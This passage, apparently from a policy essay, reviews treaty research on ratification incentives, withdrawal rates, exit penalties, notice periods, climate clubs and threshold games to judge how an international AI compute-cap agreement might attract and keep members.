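| Assistance for all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |
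| Protects a global good, not a national one | 45% fewer | Yes |

On these figures, a compute cap would have two disadvantages in attracting ratifications, because it sets a numerical target and protects a global good. Inspections and penalties would not be a further disadvantage. Help for developing countries could more than offset the first two, since treaties that offered it had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties.

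That last figure is probably too large to be the effect of the assistance alone. Negotiators are more likely to offer help to developing countries when they want nearly every country to join, and such treaties might attract many members anyway. The model's predictions are also far off for some treaties. It predicts 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had 109, and 56 for the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, which had 26.

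The finding on enforcement has a different weakness, which Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge. They recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement provision, and many such provisions may rarely be enforced. A government has little reason to avoid a treaty over penalties it never expects to face. The finding is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a provision like Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which could lead to air strikes.

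Counting ratifications also gives every country equal weight. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but a count of 109 ratifications doesn't show that. An AI agreement could do very well by this measure and still leave out most of the world's computing power.

### How often do states leave?

Withdrawal from treaties is less rare than many lawyers used to think. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) used the records of the United Nations and other organisations that keep treaties to count 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about one for every 21 of the 32,021 ratifications. Since 1975, a state had left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days.

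The withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost a member this way. Helfer infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their members, which then leave as a group. This is probably right, although his total also includes withdrawals from treaties from before 1945. Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member. Of those concluded from 1945 to 1949, 14% had lost at least one. Some of them may have become outdated, which would happen much faster to a limit on AI.

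A later count gives a much lower exit rate. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt found 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications, or one exit for every 130 ratifications. The two researchers built their databases differently, and Schmidt excludes withdrawals that states coordinated with one another. The gap is too large to treat either figure as the chance that a state will leave an AI agreement.

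Helfer also excludes bilateral treaties, but notes that the UN records many more withdrawals from them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was bilateral. A first agreement between the United States and China would be too, and it would end if either country left.

#### What leaving costs

Finke assumes that a great power would keep to a cap mainly to protect its reputation. Schmidt studied a close parallel, using 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty. He compared how often the remaining members and other states ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it. States outside the treaty showed no similar drop.

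Exits that attracted more attention did more damage. Exits from security or economic treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects. When France left an agreement on the status of NATO forces in 1966, its allies had known of its plan in advance but still reacted angrily and tried to punish it.

The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of leaving from the bad relations that may have led to it. Even if the whole 7.9% is due to the exit, that is a small penalty for a state that thinks a rival is about to overtake it. A state that expects to lead the world in AI might expect other states to need its cooperation anyway. Reputation could still discourage a government from leaving for a small advantage, and it should matter more in a larger agreement, because more states would feel let down.

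*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that many leading regional powers leave international organisations hoping for reform or a better alternative, then return with little changed. This is reassuring for most organisations, but a state that left a compute cap for a year could return with a far more capable model.

#### Do notice periods help?

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why a withdrawal clause might bring in more members. The clause reassures a government that it can leave if circumstances change or other members go. A long notice period also makes it less likely that another member will suddenly leave to take advantage of those that stay. The second argument draws on Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in their sample require at least the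 four months' notice that Finke recommends.

Normal practice is weak evidence of what works, because negotiators may choose long notice periods for withdrawal where they expect members to be tempted to leave, or short ones because a powerful government refuses a longer commitment. According to Helfer, easy exit encourages states to join but makes members less willing to invest in an agreement that others may soon abandon. If exit is too hard, states may refuse to join, or may break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome.

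A long withdrawal process can shorten a state's absence from an agreement, as it did with the Paris Agreement on climate change. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but no party could give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first three years, and the notice period was another year. As Huikuri (2023) recounts, the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost, and his successor rejoined. The United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days.

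The Paris Agreement's delay on withdrawal worked because it outlasted one government, but the three-year restriction had expired when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the United States was out again a year later. A four-year delay on leaving an AI agreement would give a government time to change its mind, but it would also bind members while an outsider built several generations of models.

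### How large a penalty brings outsiders in?

In his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus used a computer model to estimate what would persuade countries to join a "climate club". Members of the club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would gain by joining, at four carbon prices and with tariffs between zero and 10%.

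Without a tariff, no club was stable. When the agreed carbon price was $12.50 or $25 a tonne, tariffs of roughly 2 or 3% brought in nearly every region. At $50, achieving this took a tariff of around 5%, and at $100 even a 10% tariff left membership far from complete. A small penalty could therefore support a moderate limit, but the penalty had to rise quickly as the limit became more expensive. Downs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about compliance.

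These figures come from a model in which governments act purely on economic interest. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs. Retaliation would especially hurt a small founding group that traded mostly with outsiders. Real governments might also refuse to be pressured into joining, even when joining would benefit them economically.

For a country with a leading AI developer, a strict compute cap would probably resemble the $100 carbon price more than the $25 one. A tariff of a few percent is unlikely to outweigh the gains the country's government expects from AI. A chip ban might, because it would also reduce those gains.

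The coordination problem that Barrett and Dannenberg found in trade-linked agreements would also remain. Nordhaus's results show which clubs could last once formed, but not how the first members would start one.

### Games with a known danger line

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested how people behave when a catastrophe lies beyond some threshold. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups of ten players could each pay into a common fund. If the group's contributions fell short of a target, every player lost money. The players could make nonbinding pledges first.

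When the players knew that the target was 150 units, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about how much they would lose if the group missed it made little difference. When the players knew only that the target lay somewhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. A player who thought the group had already paid enough, or that it never would, had a reason to keep the money.

In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of possible targets. Players often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide, with a fairly sharp dividing line between the two. Reducing the uncertainty a little therefore helped only if it took the group across that line.

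The experiments show cause and effect more clearly than treaty records can, because the researchers set the rules and changed one thing at a time. But they are weaker evidence about how governments behave, because the players risked small sums, answered to no voters and had no armies. The players were also equal, whereas either the United States or China could make an AI agreement fail on its own.

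The result is still worrying for AI, because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. Members could publish an exact compute cap, but this would not recreate the game with a known target, because a state that exceeded the cap by 10% would have no reason to think it had caused a catastrophe. Research that showed more precisely which capabilities were dangerous would help more, especially if both American and Chinese scientists accepted it.

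### Simulating an AI agreement

There is much less evidence of this kind about AI itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, describes 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and companies developing advanced AI. International agreements appeared repeatedly in these games, as did doubts about whether they would last.

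The paper relies on the experience of the people who ran the games, who did not set out to compare treaty clauses. The designers also had to decide in advance how dangerous AI would be and how fast it would improve. The games are therefore more useful for finding problems that drafters have overlooked than for estimating how many states would join.

Finke sketches a more formal model but does not build it, relying on qualitative judgement instead. The model would treat the most important states as rational actors, each with beliefs about the risks and benefits of AI and the state's own chance of developing it first. It could then be used to compare different terms for ending the agreement. The results would depend heavily on the beliefs assumed, and governments rarely disclose theirs. The model could still be useful for finding out which beliefs would have to change before a particular clause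 stopped working.

### Why treaty records can mislead

States choose which treaties to write and join, so simply comparing treaties can give the wrong answer about the effects of their terms. Suppose negotiators include penalties only in demanding treaties, because they expect trouble with those. States later leave 1% of the easy treaties and 10% of the demanding ones. Penalties would then appear to drive members away. But without the penalties, states might have left 20% of the demanding treaties, in which case the penalties halved the withdrawal rate.

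Studies can also overestimate a treaty's effect. If only governments that already intend to comply accept penalties, treaties with penalties will look more effective than they are. This could explain part of the enforcement result that Hoffman and colleagues report. Statisticians can't adjust for what negotiators privately expected as easily as they can for a treaty's subject or age.

Speed is also a problem when applying these findings to AI. Bernauer and colleagues counted ratifications up to 2006, when some of the treaties had been open for decades. A provision that doubles membership over twenty years may add few members in the first eighteen months. Few of the treaties in these studies dealt with a technology that changed substantially within months.

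### What should carry over to AI

Practical benefits attract states that have little to lose by joining, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. These states' reason for joining does not depend on the technology, and the Multilateral Fund's apparent effect on China and India is consistent with the finding. Such benefits would probably do little to attract a government that hoped to lead the world in AI.

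A stricter cap will probably also need stronger enforcement. The tariff model, the climate club and the review of treaty effects all support this, and they use very different methods. None of them shows that any available penalty would be strong enough for a cap on the United States or China. For those two, it matters more whether each believes it would be safer if both stopped.

The laboratory results on thresholds should also apply to governments, though less strongly. Governments have more time and better advice than the players in an experiment, but they can use the same uncertainty as an excuse to continue.

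Overall withdrawal rates are probably the evidence that applies least to AI agreements. Most treaties require little of their members, so staying in is easy, and a rival rarely gains power because they stay. The few naval, nuclear and landmine cases are a small sample, but those governments were at least deciding whether to accept a military disadvantage. Drafters would learn more from these cases than from thousands of treaties that states had little reason to leave.
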